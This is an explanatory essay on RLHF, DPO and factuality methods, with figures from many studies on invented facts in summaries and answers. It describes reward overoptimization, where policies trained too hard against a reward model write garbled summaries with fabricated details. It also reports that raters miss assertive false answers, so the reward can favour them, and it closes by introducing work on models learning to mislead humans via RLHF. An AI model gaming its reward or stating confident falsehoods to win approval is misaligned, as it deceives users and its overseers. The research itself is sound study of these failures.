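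Some of the advantage came from length, because the feedback models wrote summaries closer to the 48-token limit and longer summaries can fit in more of the post. To correct for length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted each choice from the two models' identities and the ratio of the summaries' lengths, then used it to estimate the preferences at equal lengths. The larger feedback model still beat the references about 65% of the time, roughly 5 percentage points less than before. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

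Unlike the 2019 model, the larger feedback model did not succeed by copying. About 46% of the word pairs in its summaries appeared in the same order in the post, compared with 49% for the supervised model. It also summarized news articles well without any training on them. Labelers rated the overall quality of its news summaries 5.25 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.41 for the supervised Reddit model and 5.54 for the reference summaries, which were almost twice as long.

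Labelers also rated accuracy, coherence and coverage separately. The feedback models did better on all three, but the largest gain was in coverage, meaning how much of the important information a summary includes. That fits the instructions for comparing summaries, which listed the qualities of a good summary roughly in order of importance, with "essence" and clarity ahead of accuracy.

In one comparison, four of seven labelers chose an inaccurate summary over an accurate one. A woman whose mother left when she was 14 had written that she was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. The inaccurate summary said that she had doubts about trying on dresses and about her bridal party, but she had not said that she doubted whether to try on dresses. The accurate summary mentioned only her fear of bursting into tears and offending her mother-in-law.

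The researchers picked this example to show the trade-off, so it isn't typical. A reward fitted to those seven votes would be 0.29 higher for the inaccurate summary. Labelers may have been right to prefer it, since the misstatement was small and the other summary left out most of the story. But with a single score, enough good coverage can outweigh any unsupported statement, and how much is enough depends on the labelers and their instructions.

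### What the reward model noticed

A reward can reflect the importance of errors only if the reward model detects them. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by asking labelers to improve summaries with as few changes as possible. The larger reward model scored the edited version higher in 82.8% of cases, and a separate group of people preferred it in 84.1%. The researchers also swapped the roles of the people in summaries, which would barely change a word-overlap score. The reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

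The reward model did worse when an improvement made the summary shorter. It favoured the better version in 62.6% of those cases, compared with 76.4% for people. The best fix for an unsupported detail is often to delete it, so a bias towards length could sometimes lead the reward model to prefer the summary that keeps the detail.

The smaller reward model had also learned to favor summaries containing a request for advice, even when the post had none. About two thirds of the posts in the dataset were about relationships, and many of the people who wrote them wanted advice. The researchers took posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people do not ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the reference summaries. The smaller model scored the version with the invented question higher about 66% of the time, compared with about 25% for the larger model.

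Some of the labelers' edits changed a single fact, and they give an idea of what such a change was worth:

- Correcting "I don't like her" to "I still like her" raised the score by 0.64.
- Changing a girl's feelings from "loved" to "liked" raised it by 0.82.
- In a story about a friend who smashed the writer's phone, changing the loss from a friend to a phone lowered the score by 0.64, although the labeler considered this an improvement.

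A gap of 0.64 corresponds to a prediction that only 65% of labelers will prefer the corrected summary, even though the original reversed the writer's feelings. The researchers drew these examples from edits that changed the score by more than 0.5, and many other small edits must therefore have changed it less. The 95% agreement in the death-toll example was probably too high for Reddit posts. People preferred the edited summaries 84.1% of the time on average, which corresponds to a gap of 1.67.

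The choice of training pairs may also affect how well the reward reflects factual accuracy. Gooding and Mansoor trained four 13-billion-parameter reward models, each on a different selection of 2,000 comparisons from the OpenAI data. They measured the rank correlation between the models' scores and experts' ratings of news summaries, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relationship.

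| Comparisons used for training | Factual consistency | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.29 | −0.13 | 0.09 |
| Spread of agreement levels | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Random selection | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

The model trained on a spread of agreement levels best predicted labelers' choices on new pairs, but it was much worse at judging factual consistency than the model trained on clear-cut cases. Choosing the reward model with the highest test accuracy would therefore have meant choosing one that was poor at detecting false statements. Chance probably played a large part in these differences, though, because the random selection had much the same mix of agreement levels as the deliberate spread, yet the model trained on it had twice the correlation with factual consistency.

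### Optimising the reward too far

A reward model is reliable only for summaries similar to those that labelers compared, and reinforcement learning makes the policy's summaries less similar to them. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties. Labelers liked the summaries more at first. With further optimisation, their ratings fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually summaries with higher reward model scores were worse.

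The most extreme policy had a KL divergence of about 250 nats from the supervised model, compared with 14 for the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Most of its summaries end with a rude demand for a change of "policy" or behaviour, followed by "pls halp".

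The researchers note that these summaries still convey the rough gist, but they also contain apparent inventions. The "compromise offer" appears in summaries about a landlord, a roommate, an employee who watches Netflix all day and a person looking for work, and it is unlikely that all of these posts mentioned one. The job seeker had been laid off almost a year earlier and was deep in debt. According to the policy's summary, they were putting off the job search for "medical reasons", which are not in the reference summary. Training on a reward can therefore introduce its own invented facts if they score well.

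*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect more precisely by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labelers. This made it possible to compare the score that the policy was trained on with the score that was supposed to matter. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the true gain from reinforcement learning follows the curve

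gain = d (a − b log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model's size and training data. The gain rises, peaks when log d = a/b − 1, and is back to zero when log d = a/b. By then d is 2.7 times its value at the peak, and the KL divergence is 7.4 times as large.

In these experiments, the KL penalty did not measurably improve the true gain at a given distance from the initial policy. It seems to work mainly by limiting how far the policy moves, in which case stopping training earlier should have much the same effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, and that correcting for length did not remove overoptimization.

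More comparisons make the reward model more reliable, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. Leaving out constants,

gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

The logarithm comes from treating the task as picking the best of many random answers. If the answers' true scores follow a bell curve, the best of n is expected to score about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, and M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, this form accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in the results.

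By this formula, doubling the OpenAI group's roughly 65,000 comparisons would increase the achievable gain by only about 3%, even with a suitable KL budget. Improving each comparison, for example by having labelers check facts more carefully, could help more than collecting more of the same kind.

### Whose criteria the evaluation used

The same pool of people seems to have supplied the training comparisons and judged the final summaries. The researchers had taught them what a good summary was, given them feedback and dismissed the worst performers. A model trained on these people's choices should please them more than a model trained without those choices. Critics pointed this out in 2020 and asked how much one could learn from the result.

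The high agreement between labelers and researchers is a partial answer, since it suggests that the labelers applied the intended criteria and did not just share a few odd tastes. The checks on length and copying rule out two simple shortcuts. But in the 2019 project, labelers almost always preferred the model's summaries to human ones, even though the model mostly copied. The accuracy ratings in the 2020 study also came from labelers instead of an independent fact check, so an error that labelers tended to overlook would have gone undetected in both the reward and the evaluation.

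### Would better demonstrations have done as well?

Stiennon and colleagues left this question open because they trained their supervised models on Reddit users' own summaries and judged better demonstrations too expensive to collect. A year later, Wu and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, tested it in their work on novels. They had the same trained labelers both write summaries of passages and compare the models' summaries, then trained versions of a 6-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of these demonstrations and comparisons. A model trained on 5,000 of each did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. A model trained on 10,000 of each did significantly better than one trained on 20,000 demonstrations.

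Comparisons were also three times as fast to collect, so the mixed datasets took about a third less labeler time than the equivalent number of demonstrations. This is good evidence that the advantage of comparisons does not come only from poor demonstrations. The evidence applies to models that have already learned from several thousand good examples. The measure was overall quality, so it doesn't show whether the models trained on comparisons invented fewer facts.

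*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) found a similar pattern with more recent models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. With fewer than 1,000 examples in total, using only demonstrations worked best. As the total grew beyond that, raising the share of comparisons usually gave better results. For summarisation, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with three quarters demonstrations. However, the demonstrations for this task were again the original Reddit summaries, so the comparison is unfair to SFT in the same way as in 2020.

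*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) improved the demonstrations instead. The researchers had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human comparisons, summarise 100 Reddit posts. A person commented on what was wrong with each summary, and InstructGPT used the comment to write 20 revised versions. The researchers kept the version whose meaning was closest to the comment, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 results with the ordinary likelihood loss.

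Evaluators preferred this model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned on InstructGPT's unrevised summaries. Better demonstrations may therefore let SFT match the human references with very little data, although the test covered only 100 posts and each figure has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The 51% is below the 61% and 65% that the OpenAI group reported, but the models, evaluators and amounts of data differed too much for a direct comparison. The model that wrote the demonstrations had also learned from comparisons itself, so the result can't be credited to demonstrations alone.

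## Training directly on preferred and rejected answers

The OpenAI group's method needs a reward model, a value function and a policy that keeps writing new summaries throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the policy on a fixed set of comparisons between answers, without a reward model, a value function or newly written answers. Its loss is not much more complicated than that of SFT, and it compares the policy with a frozen copy of the model it started from, usually the supervised model.

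### From the best policy to a loss

The derivation starts from the best policy under a KL penalty, where p₀ is again the supervised model:

p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Reinforcement learning takes the reward r as given and searches for p*. Rafailov and colleagues instead solve the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [p*(y | x) / p₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Every policy therefore implies a reward, which is high for answers that the policy has made more probable than the supervised model did. Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible text. But the reward model's loss, −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), uses only the difference between the preferred answer y⁺ and the rejected answer y⁻. Both answer the same prompt, so log Z(x) cancels. Putting the policy in training, p, in place of p* gives the DPO loss, written here without the prompt:

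loss = −log σ(m), where m = β log [p(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺)] − β log [p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻)]

The loss is still the negative log probability of the labeler's choice, but the policy itself takes the place of the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy can represent any reward up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. That amount changes neither the comparisons nor the best policy, so replacing the reward model this way loses little.

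The gradient of the loss is

gradient = −β σ(−m) [∇ log p(y⁺) − ∇ log p(y⁻)]

The bracket is an SFT step towards the preferred answer minus an SFT step towards the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) is the probability, under the policy's implied reward, that the rejected answer is the better one. It is 0.5 at the start of training, when the policy and the supervised model are identical, and 0.05 once m reaches 2.94. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the model degenerate.

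### What each token receives

The log probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so m is a sum too. If the preferred answer is "The blaze killed three people" and the rejected answer is "The blaze killed seven people", the first three tokens and their contexts are the same in both, so their terms cancel in the loss and the gradient.

At the fourth token, both answers draw on the same set of probabilities. An SFT step towards "three" raises its logit by one minus its probability and lowers every other logit by that token's probability. Subtracting the same step for "seven" leaves a simple push on the logits:

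- +1 for "three"
- −1 for "seven"
- 0 for every other token

Training multiplies all of these by βσ(−m). Because m measures only the change since training began, the initial push does not depend on how probable either number was. Model A, which already gives "three" a probability of 0.90, gets the same initial push as Model B.

The word "people" does not cancel, because it follows different text in the two answers. DPO makes it more probable after "killed three" and less probable after "killed seven", although the word is fine in both places. If a long answer has one wrong date near the beginning, hundreds of harmless tokens after it may be penalized too.

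Now suppose the rejected answer is "A fire left seven people dead". Nothing cancels, and each of its tokens is pushed down by one minus its probability, times the common factor. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.10 and "seven" 0.70, the pushes are 0.90 and 0.30 before multiplying by that factor, so the false "seven" gets a third of the correction that the harmless "A" gets.

DPO compares whole answers, so a single pair doesn't show which words made one answer worse. Training on many pairs can partly fix this. If "A" and "fire" appear in preferred answers as often as in rejected ones, the updates to their probabilities should largely cancel, while the updates to unsupported numbers accumulate. But updates also accumulate for any other consistent difference between preferred and rejected answers, such as length or a confident tone. How accurately DPO penalizes a false fact therefore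 depends on how well the pairs isolate that fact.

Developers can build pairs that isolate errors better. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) describes one method for this, Step-DPO, as a forerunner of its own work. Step-DPO finds the first wrong step in a solution and compares a right and a wrong continuation of the same correct beginning. The shared steps then cancel out, but someone still has to find the error, which is as much work as marking the wrong words in a text.

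Dutulescu and colleagues' own method needs no such search. For each token in a rejected answer, they compare the gradient that would make the token more probable with the gradient of the preferred answer and with the average gradient of all preferred answers. If the token's gradient points the same way as either, they reduce its penalty, because penalising it would probably harm something useful. The penalty weights range from about 0.27 to 0.73, so even the most protected token keeps part of its penalty.

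They tested this on the supervised version of OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters, using about 209,000 pairs. The average score on 11 tests was 39.9% before training, 41.0% after standard DPO and 42.0% after DPO with the weights. When they lowered β to 0.002, which lets the policy move much further from its starting point, standard DPO lost almost all of its performance, while the weighted version reached 47.8%. Random weights with the same average did worse than the calculated ones. This is good evidence that penalising the correct parts of rejected answers harms the model. The evidence about facts is weaker, because the tests were mostly of mathematics, reasoning and code, and in the main comparison the score on graduate-level science questions fell below the supervised model's.

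### When the preferred answer becomes less probable

The DPO loss depends only on how much the preferred answer's probability changes relative to the rejected answer's. It is the same whether the preferred answer becomes ten times as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable, or the preferred answer falls to a tenth of its original probability and the rejected one to a thousandth. In the second case, the lost probability goes to other answers, which no labeler has judged. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

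They showed that it can happen in about the simplest possible setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one word whether it agreed. After a short round of SFT on the preferred words, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the preferred word's probability before DPO and its lowest probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained |
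|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama 3, 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo, 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | a variant of "No"; variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma, 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |

The first row is harmless, though it looks alarming, because the model still outputs "yes" with different spacing or capitals. In the other rows, some of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning.

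This happens because a model computes each word's logit by multiplying a vector for the current context by a vector for that word. Suppose one component of the word vectors records how affirmative a word is, with −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". To raise "No" relative to "Never", training shifts the context vector in the affirmative direction, because "No" is the less negative of the two. A shift of 1 changes the logits by −2, −1 and +1, which raises "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but raises "Yes" relative to both. Training also changes the word vectors, which helps "No", though evidently not always enough to offset this.

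By this account, displacement should be worst when the model represents the two answers similarly. Razin and colleagues confirmed that a similarity score based on the model's internal vectors identifies the training pairs that contribute most to displacement. This is a problem for teaching facts with DPO, because the pairs that best isolate a wrong date are nearly identical, so they may also be the most likely to lower the probability of the right date. If training shifts probability from "three" to "four" instead of to the correct "seven", the summary is still wrong.

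Whether displacement does harm depends on how many other answers would be acceptable. A Reddit post has many good summaries, but *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO tends to hurt performance in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct. Questions about dates and names also have few correct answers.

Even summaries get worse if training goes on long enough. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on pairs of Reddit summaries for four passes. Of the preferred summaries whose probability fell during the first pass, 99.63% became less probable in every later pass. GPT-4 rated the trained model's summaries better than the original model's 51.8% of the time after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four.

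Pipano and colleagues trace the problem to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The original objective applies this penalty to all possible answers, but they prove that the same DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective that applies it only to answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, the best solution to the weaker objective gives every answer in the dataset, preferred or not, at most 1/e (about 37%) of its original probability. They changed the penalty so that it pushes a preferred answer's probability back up more strongly the further it falls. Of the summaries that lost probability in the first pass, only 4.21% then kept losing it. GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries about 51% of the time after one, two and four passes, so the change prevented deterioration without making the summaries much better than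 the original model's.

A more common fix adds the SFT loss on the preferred answer to the DPO loss. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), preferred answers largely kept their probability when training included this term, but the experiment had no run without it for comparison. Razin and colleagues trained a model to refuse unsafe requests and found this fix less effective than removing pairs with very similar answers. Plain DPO had lowered the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% rather than raising it. The SFT term also brings back the likelihood loss, which penalizes an improbable synonym as much as an equally improbable date.

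### Ranking answers by their facts

DPO does not require the preferences to come from people. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used software to choose the more accurate of two answers. Their reason was similar to the OpenAI group's complaint about maximum likelihood. If asked where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, a model that always wrote "idk, probably Paris?" would be right, but it would have an extremely high loss on any other wording. A model that spread its probability over many phrasings and many places, including Antarctica, would probably have a much lower loss.

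They had Llama 1, a 7-billion-parameter model, write ten biographies of each of 296 well-known people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. GPT-3.5 split every answer into single claims, and one of two methods scored them:

- FActScore, an existing measure, uses a small model to check each claim against Wikipedia. The answer's score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.
- The confidence method turns each claim into a question and has Llama 1 answer it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of the most common answer, and the answer's score is the average over its claims.

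In every pair of answers to the same prompt, the higher-scoring answer became the preferred one. The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect facts per answer for Llama 2 trained on these pairs.

| Training of Llama 2, 7B | Biographies: correct | Incorrect | Medical: correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Meta's chat version | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
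| DPO, pairs from FActScore | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO, pairs from confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Training on pairs from FActScore cut errors in biographies by more than 60% and increased the number of correct facts, so the model did not improve just by writing less. The confidence method removed about as many errors but also a few correct facts. With both methods, the sentences became simpler and more direct, and some biographies no longer described events in chronological order.

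Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to choose the training pairs and to measure the result, so the model might have learned to score well without becoming more accurate. To test this, the researchers asked people to check answers from the Llama 1 models against Wikipedia. By this count, accuracy rose from 58% to 85% in biographies and from 66% to 84% in medical answers. Training therefore did improve accuracy, at least for small models trained and tested on the same kind of question.

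### Accurate text from a better-informed writer

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether accurate answers from a model that can look things up make good training material. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 wrote much more accurate biographies when given retrieved passages, so they used these biographies as SFT demonstrations and as preferred answers for DPO.

| Training | Demonstration or preferred answer | Rejected answer | Share correct | Correct facts | Incorrect facts |
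|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| None, with retrieval | – | – | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT | Own text | – | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT | Text written with retrieval | – | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO | Own text, higher FActScore | Own text, lower FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO | Text written with retrieval | Own text | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

SFT on the more accurate biographies made the model slightly less accurate than SFT on the model's own biographies. DPO on the more accurate ones was far worse, with almost three errors for every correct fact. Lin and colleagues conclude that the retrieved facts were new to the model and that training on them taught it to state things it had not learned, which agrees with Gekhman and colleagues' findings on SFT.

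The damage may have been so much greater because DPO trains the model on the differences between preferred and rejected answers. All the preferred biographies came from one kind of writer and all the rejected ones from another. The model could not check which facts were true, but it could learn any other difference between the two groups, such as how specific the details were. When both biographies in a pair came from the model itself, they presumably differed more in accuracy and less in other ways.

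Lin and colleagues built their full method, FLAME, on this result and applied it to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The model first classifies each instruction by whether it calls for facts. If it does, the SFT demonstration comes from the base model instead of a person. DPO then uses two sets of answer pairs, one ranked by how well the answers follow the instruction and the other by the share of claims that retrieved evidence supports. Lin and colleagues drop a factuality pair if its two answers differ too much in how well they follow the instruction, which roughly isolates differences in factuality.

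| Training of Llama 2, 70B | Share correct in biographies | Correct facts | Incorrect facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human demonstrations | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| The same, then DPO for following instructions | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| The same SFT, then DPO for factuality | 47.1% | 19.8 | 23.9 |
| FLAME's SFT stage | 49.5% | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| FLAME's SFT and DPO stages | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 |

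In the usual comparison, 47.9% of the facts in FLAME's biographies were correct, versus 42.3% for standard two-stage training. FLAME's biographies contained about 19% fewer errors and slightly more correct facts, and GPT-4 judged the two models about equally good at following instructions. But the most accurate biographies in the table came from FLAME's SFT stage alone. Adding DPO added six correct facts and nine errors per biography. On two other sets of factual questions, however, the DPO stage raised the share of correct facts by about 5 and 7 points.

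Length accounts for much of this pattern. Biographies were 22% longer after DPO for following instructions than after SFT on human demonstrations, but 5% shorter after DPO for factuality alone. Both kinds of DPO made the model better at following instructions, though DPO for factuality helped less. The model trained with the full method gave detailed answers about famous people but said less about obscure ones, such as the actor Marianne McAndrew. Saying less about obscure people is a sensible way to avoid errors, though some readers would call the answers vaguer.

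The gain from the SFT stage may depend on the model, since Becker and colleagues found none with a much smaller one. When a base model writes its own training text, it can include mistaken or made-up claims, and this method keeps them all.

### Correcting preferences that favour false answers

Lin and colleagues added factuality pairs to ordinary preference data but did not change the existing labels, which can favor factually wrong answers. For example, when comparing answers to a question about the capital of Australia, people may prefer a fluent one about Sydney, "its largest and most iconic city", to the single word "Canberra". Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, where they present F-DPO, a method for correcting such pairs.

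They started with about 80,000 existing preference pairs and had GPT-4o mini label each answer as factual or hallucinated. They also had a model rewrite correct answers with two or three plausible errors. When such a copy is the rejected answer to its original, the pair comes close to the ideal case in which only the facts differ. F-DPO then makes two changes:

1. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, swap them.
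2. If only the preferred answer is factual, subtract a fixed margin λ from the gap before computing the loss, so that it becomes −log σ(m − βλ).

The second change adds an explicit penalty for factual errors, λ, which Chaduvula and colleagues set to 100. With β at 0.1, a common choice, βλ is 10. Once m has grown to 3, an ordinary pair has a weight of σ(−3), or 0.05, and has little further effect on training. A pair with a factual difference still has a weight of σ(7), or 0.999, about 21 times as much. Within the pair, however, the correction is still spread across every token after the first difference.

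They trained seven open models on 45,000 pairs and had GPT-4o mini score answers to held-out prompts for factual accuracy from 0 to 10. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that scored below 5. For Qwen3-8B it was 0.424 before training, 0.302 after standard DPO and 0.084 after F-DPO. Adding only swapping to standard DPO lowered the rate to 0.280, and adding only the margin lowered it to 0.150, so the margin mattered more. Compared with the original models, F-DPO lowered the rate for six of the seven and raised it for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, from 0.098 to 0.116.

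The fivefold drop in Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate probably overstates how much its factual accuracy improved. GPT-4o mini supplied both the training labels and the final scores, although its scores correlated well (0.8) with human ratings on a sample. Its factuality scores also reflected more than factual accuracy. In one example, a user asks for a guide to breaking a government agency's encryption. The model trained with standard DPO starts to comply and gets 1 out of 10 for factuality, while the F-DPO model declines and gets 9. If the test prompts included many such requests, some of the drop came from refusals. On AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 general prompts, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate rose from an already low 0.017 to 0.030 after F-DPO, and its helpfulness score fell from 8.21 to 8.00.

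TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, avoids the problem of the judge. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chose the true answer 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after standard DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. When the same model wrote answers to these questions, they overlapped slightly less with the reference answers, which Chaduvula and colleagues attribute to a more cautious and concise style. They don't report the answers' lengths, so it is hard to say how much content was lost. Training should not have rewarded outright vagueness, because GPT-4o mini was told to label vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated.

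## Whether preference training reduces invented facts

With InstructGPT, OpenAI applied the method it had developed on Reddit summaries to a general assistant. OpenAI's January 2022 announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, gives rates of invented facts for tasks such as summarising an article, where the customer supplied a text and the answer should have added nothing to it. InstructGPT, which was trained with human comparisons, made something up in 17.2% of its answers. That was less than the 41.4% for GPT-3, the base model, but more than the 7.8% for a model trained only on demonstrations.

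*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind the announcement, reports a 21% rate of invented facts for InstructGPT. The paper presents this as an improvement on GPT-3, which it was, but SFT alone had done better. Labelers nevertheless preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the largest supervised model about 73% of the time, across prompts of all kinds.

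### Why InstructGPT did worse than SFT

Some readers of Goldberg's post cited this result against the argument that demonstrations can teach a model to guess. But that argument covers only questions the model must answer from memory. A fairer test would use questions without supplying a text.

Ouyang and colleagues ran one such test, TruthfulQA, whose questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, invite common misconceptions. The models wrote short answers, and an automatic grader judged whether each was true and whether it was informative. InstructGPT is the version that was trained with some ordinary pretraining text mixed into the reinforcement learning.

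| Model | True and informative, 1.3B | 6B | 175B | True, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 19.3% | 18.6% | 25.1% | 28.4% |
| SFT | 26.7% | 25.3% | 27.1% | 51.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only after SFT | 52.4% | 57.4% | 75.2% | 75.5% |
| InstructGPT | 28.5% | 46.4% | 68.9% | 71.2% |

Here the order is reversed, and the largest InstructGPT gave true and informative answers more than twice as often as the supervised model of the same size. About half of the supervised model's answers were true, but nearly half of those were uninformative. The smallest InstructGPT did only slightly better than the supervised model.

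Human feedback probably reduces misconceptions more easily than invented details, because a labeler may well recognise a myth and mark it down but is less likely to know where an obscure chemist was born.

Both results can be true because they come from different kinds of task, but that does not explain why InstructGPT added more to the texts it was given. One reader of Goldberg's post, citing the paper's appendix, which breaks the rates down by model size, replied that SFT had the lower rate only at 175 billion parameters, and by a small margin. This is hard to reconcile with the combined figures. If SFT had no advantage at the two smaller sizes and each size counted equally, it would need an advantage of at least 28 points at the largest size to produce the overall gap of 9.4 points. The combined figures could still be misleading if labelers rated a different mix of sizes for each method.

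The two models also had different supervised training. The SFT models in the comparison were trained for 16 passes over the demonstrations, while InstructGPT's reinforcement learning started from models trained for only two, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. Some of the gap may come from InstructGPT's having less training in imitating careful answers.

Length could matter too. Labelers marked each answer as containing invented material or not, so a longer answer had more chances to fail. If each sentence has a 2.7% chance of containing an invention, the share of answers with at least one is

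1 − 0.973ⁿ, where n is the number of sentences

This gives 7.9% for three sentences and 17.4% for seven. An answer a little over twice as long would produce about the whole gap with no change in the model's accuracy per sentence.

The labels may also be part of the cause. When the criteria for a good answer conflicted, as when a user asked for something harmful, OpenAI had labelers put helpfulness first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned from judgements that gave truth a lower priority than the evaluation did. It also had few examples of tasks based on a supplied text. Summarisation, questions about a supplied text and extraction made up 8.7% of the prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. Adding material is a fault in a summary but expected in a story, and a reward model trained mostly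 on open-ended tasks may not separate the two cleanly.

One of the mistakes in the paper shows that a model can hedge its answer and still invent facts. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT cited invented experts who believe that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. It offered two more theories, then added that there was no hard scientific evidence for any of them. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the model's acceptance of the false premise to a shortage of questions with false premises in training. They also suspect that the model hedges too much because they had told labelers to reward humility.

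### Errors that raters miss

Preference training can discourage an invented fact only if raters notice it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much factual errors affect people's ratings and how many of the errors people find.

Crowdworkers rated 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by four models and by humans. They scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error, and a regression estimated how far each kind lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of the prompt also lowered it, but by much less.

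The error checks were unreliable. Workers agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind of error. They were more likely to mark an answer as factually wrong when it belonged to a different prompt, even though being irrelevant does not make an answer false. They also reported factual errors in 8.3% of the human-written texts, a higher rate than for any of the models.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told the models to answer either cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers checked 1,500 answers, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and the researchers checked a sample of 300. The table shows the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

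| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers' count | Researchers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error the workers reported was real, they found only about 21% of the false answers written in an ordinary tone, 57% of the cautious ones and 9% of the assertive ones. The researchers knew what they were looking for, so their counts are not neutral, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter. But neither easily explains a gap as wide as that between 2.2% and 24.6%.

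If we again assume that raters who miss an error pick at random, we can convert these detection rates into reward gaps between a true answer and a false one. The gap is about 1.3 for the cautious tone, 0.4 for the ordinary one and 0.2 for the assertive one, compared with 2.94 when 95% of raters reject a false death toll. A false statement therefore lowers the reward least when the model makes it assertively.

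Preference training can even give a false answer a higher reward than a true one. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and how highly people rated it. Suppose raters compare a false assertive answer with a true cautious one, and those who miss the error choose the assertive answer 60% of the time. The true answer then gets 45% of all votes, and the best-fitting reward is 0.18 higher for the false one.

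Some evidence suggests that this happens in training. At the same level of quality, people rated Llama 2's chat version, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning, as more assertive than the other models. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in many other ways. They suggest that trained and properly paid raters would do better, and OpenAI did train its labelers closely. But to save money, OpenAI had most of InstructGPT's comparisons labeled by only one person each, so an error that person missed would usually have gone into the reward model uncorrected.

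### Training a model to win approval

A rater who overlooks an error does limited harm if the model keeps making the same errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes the remaining errors harder to find.

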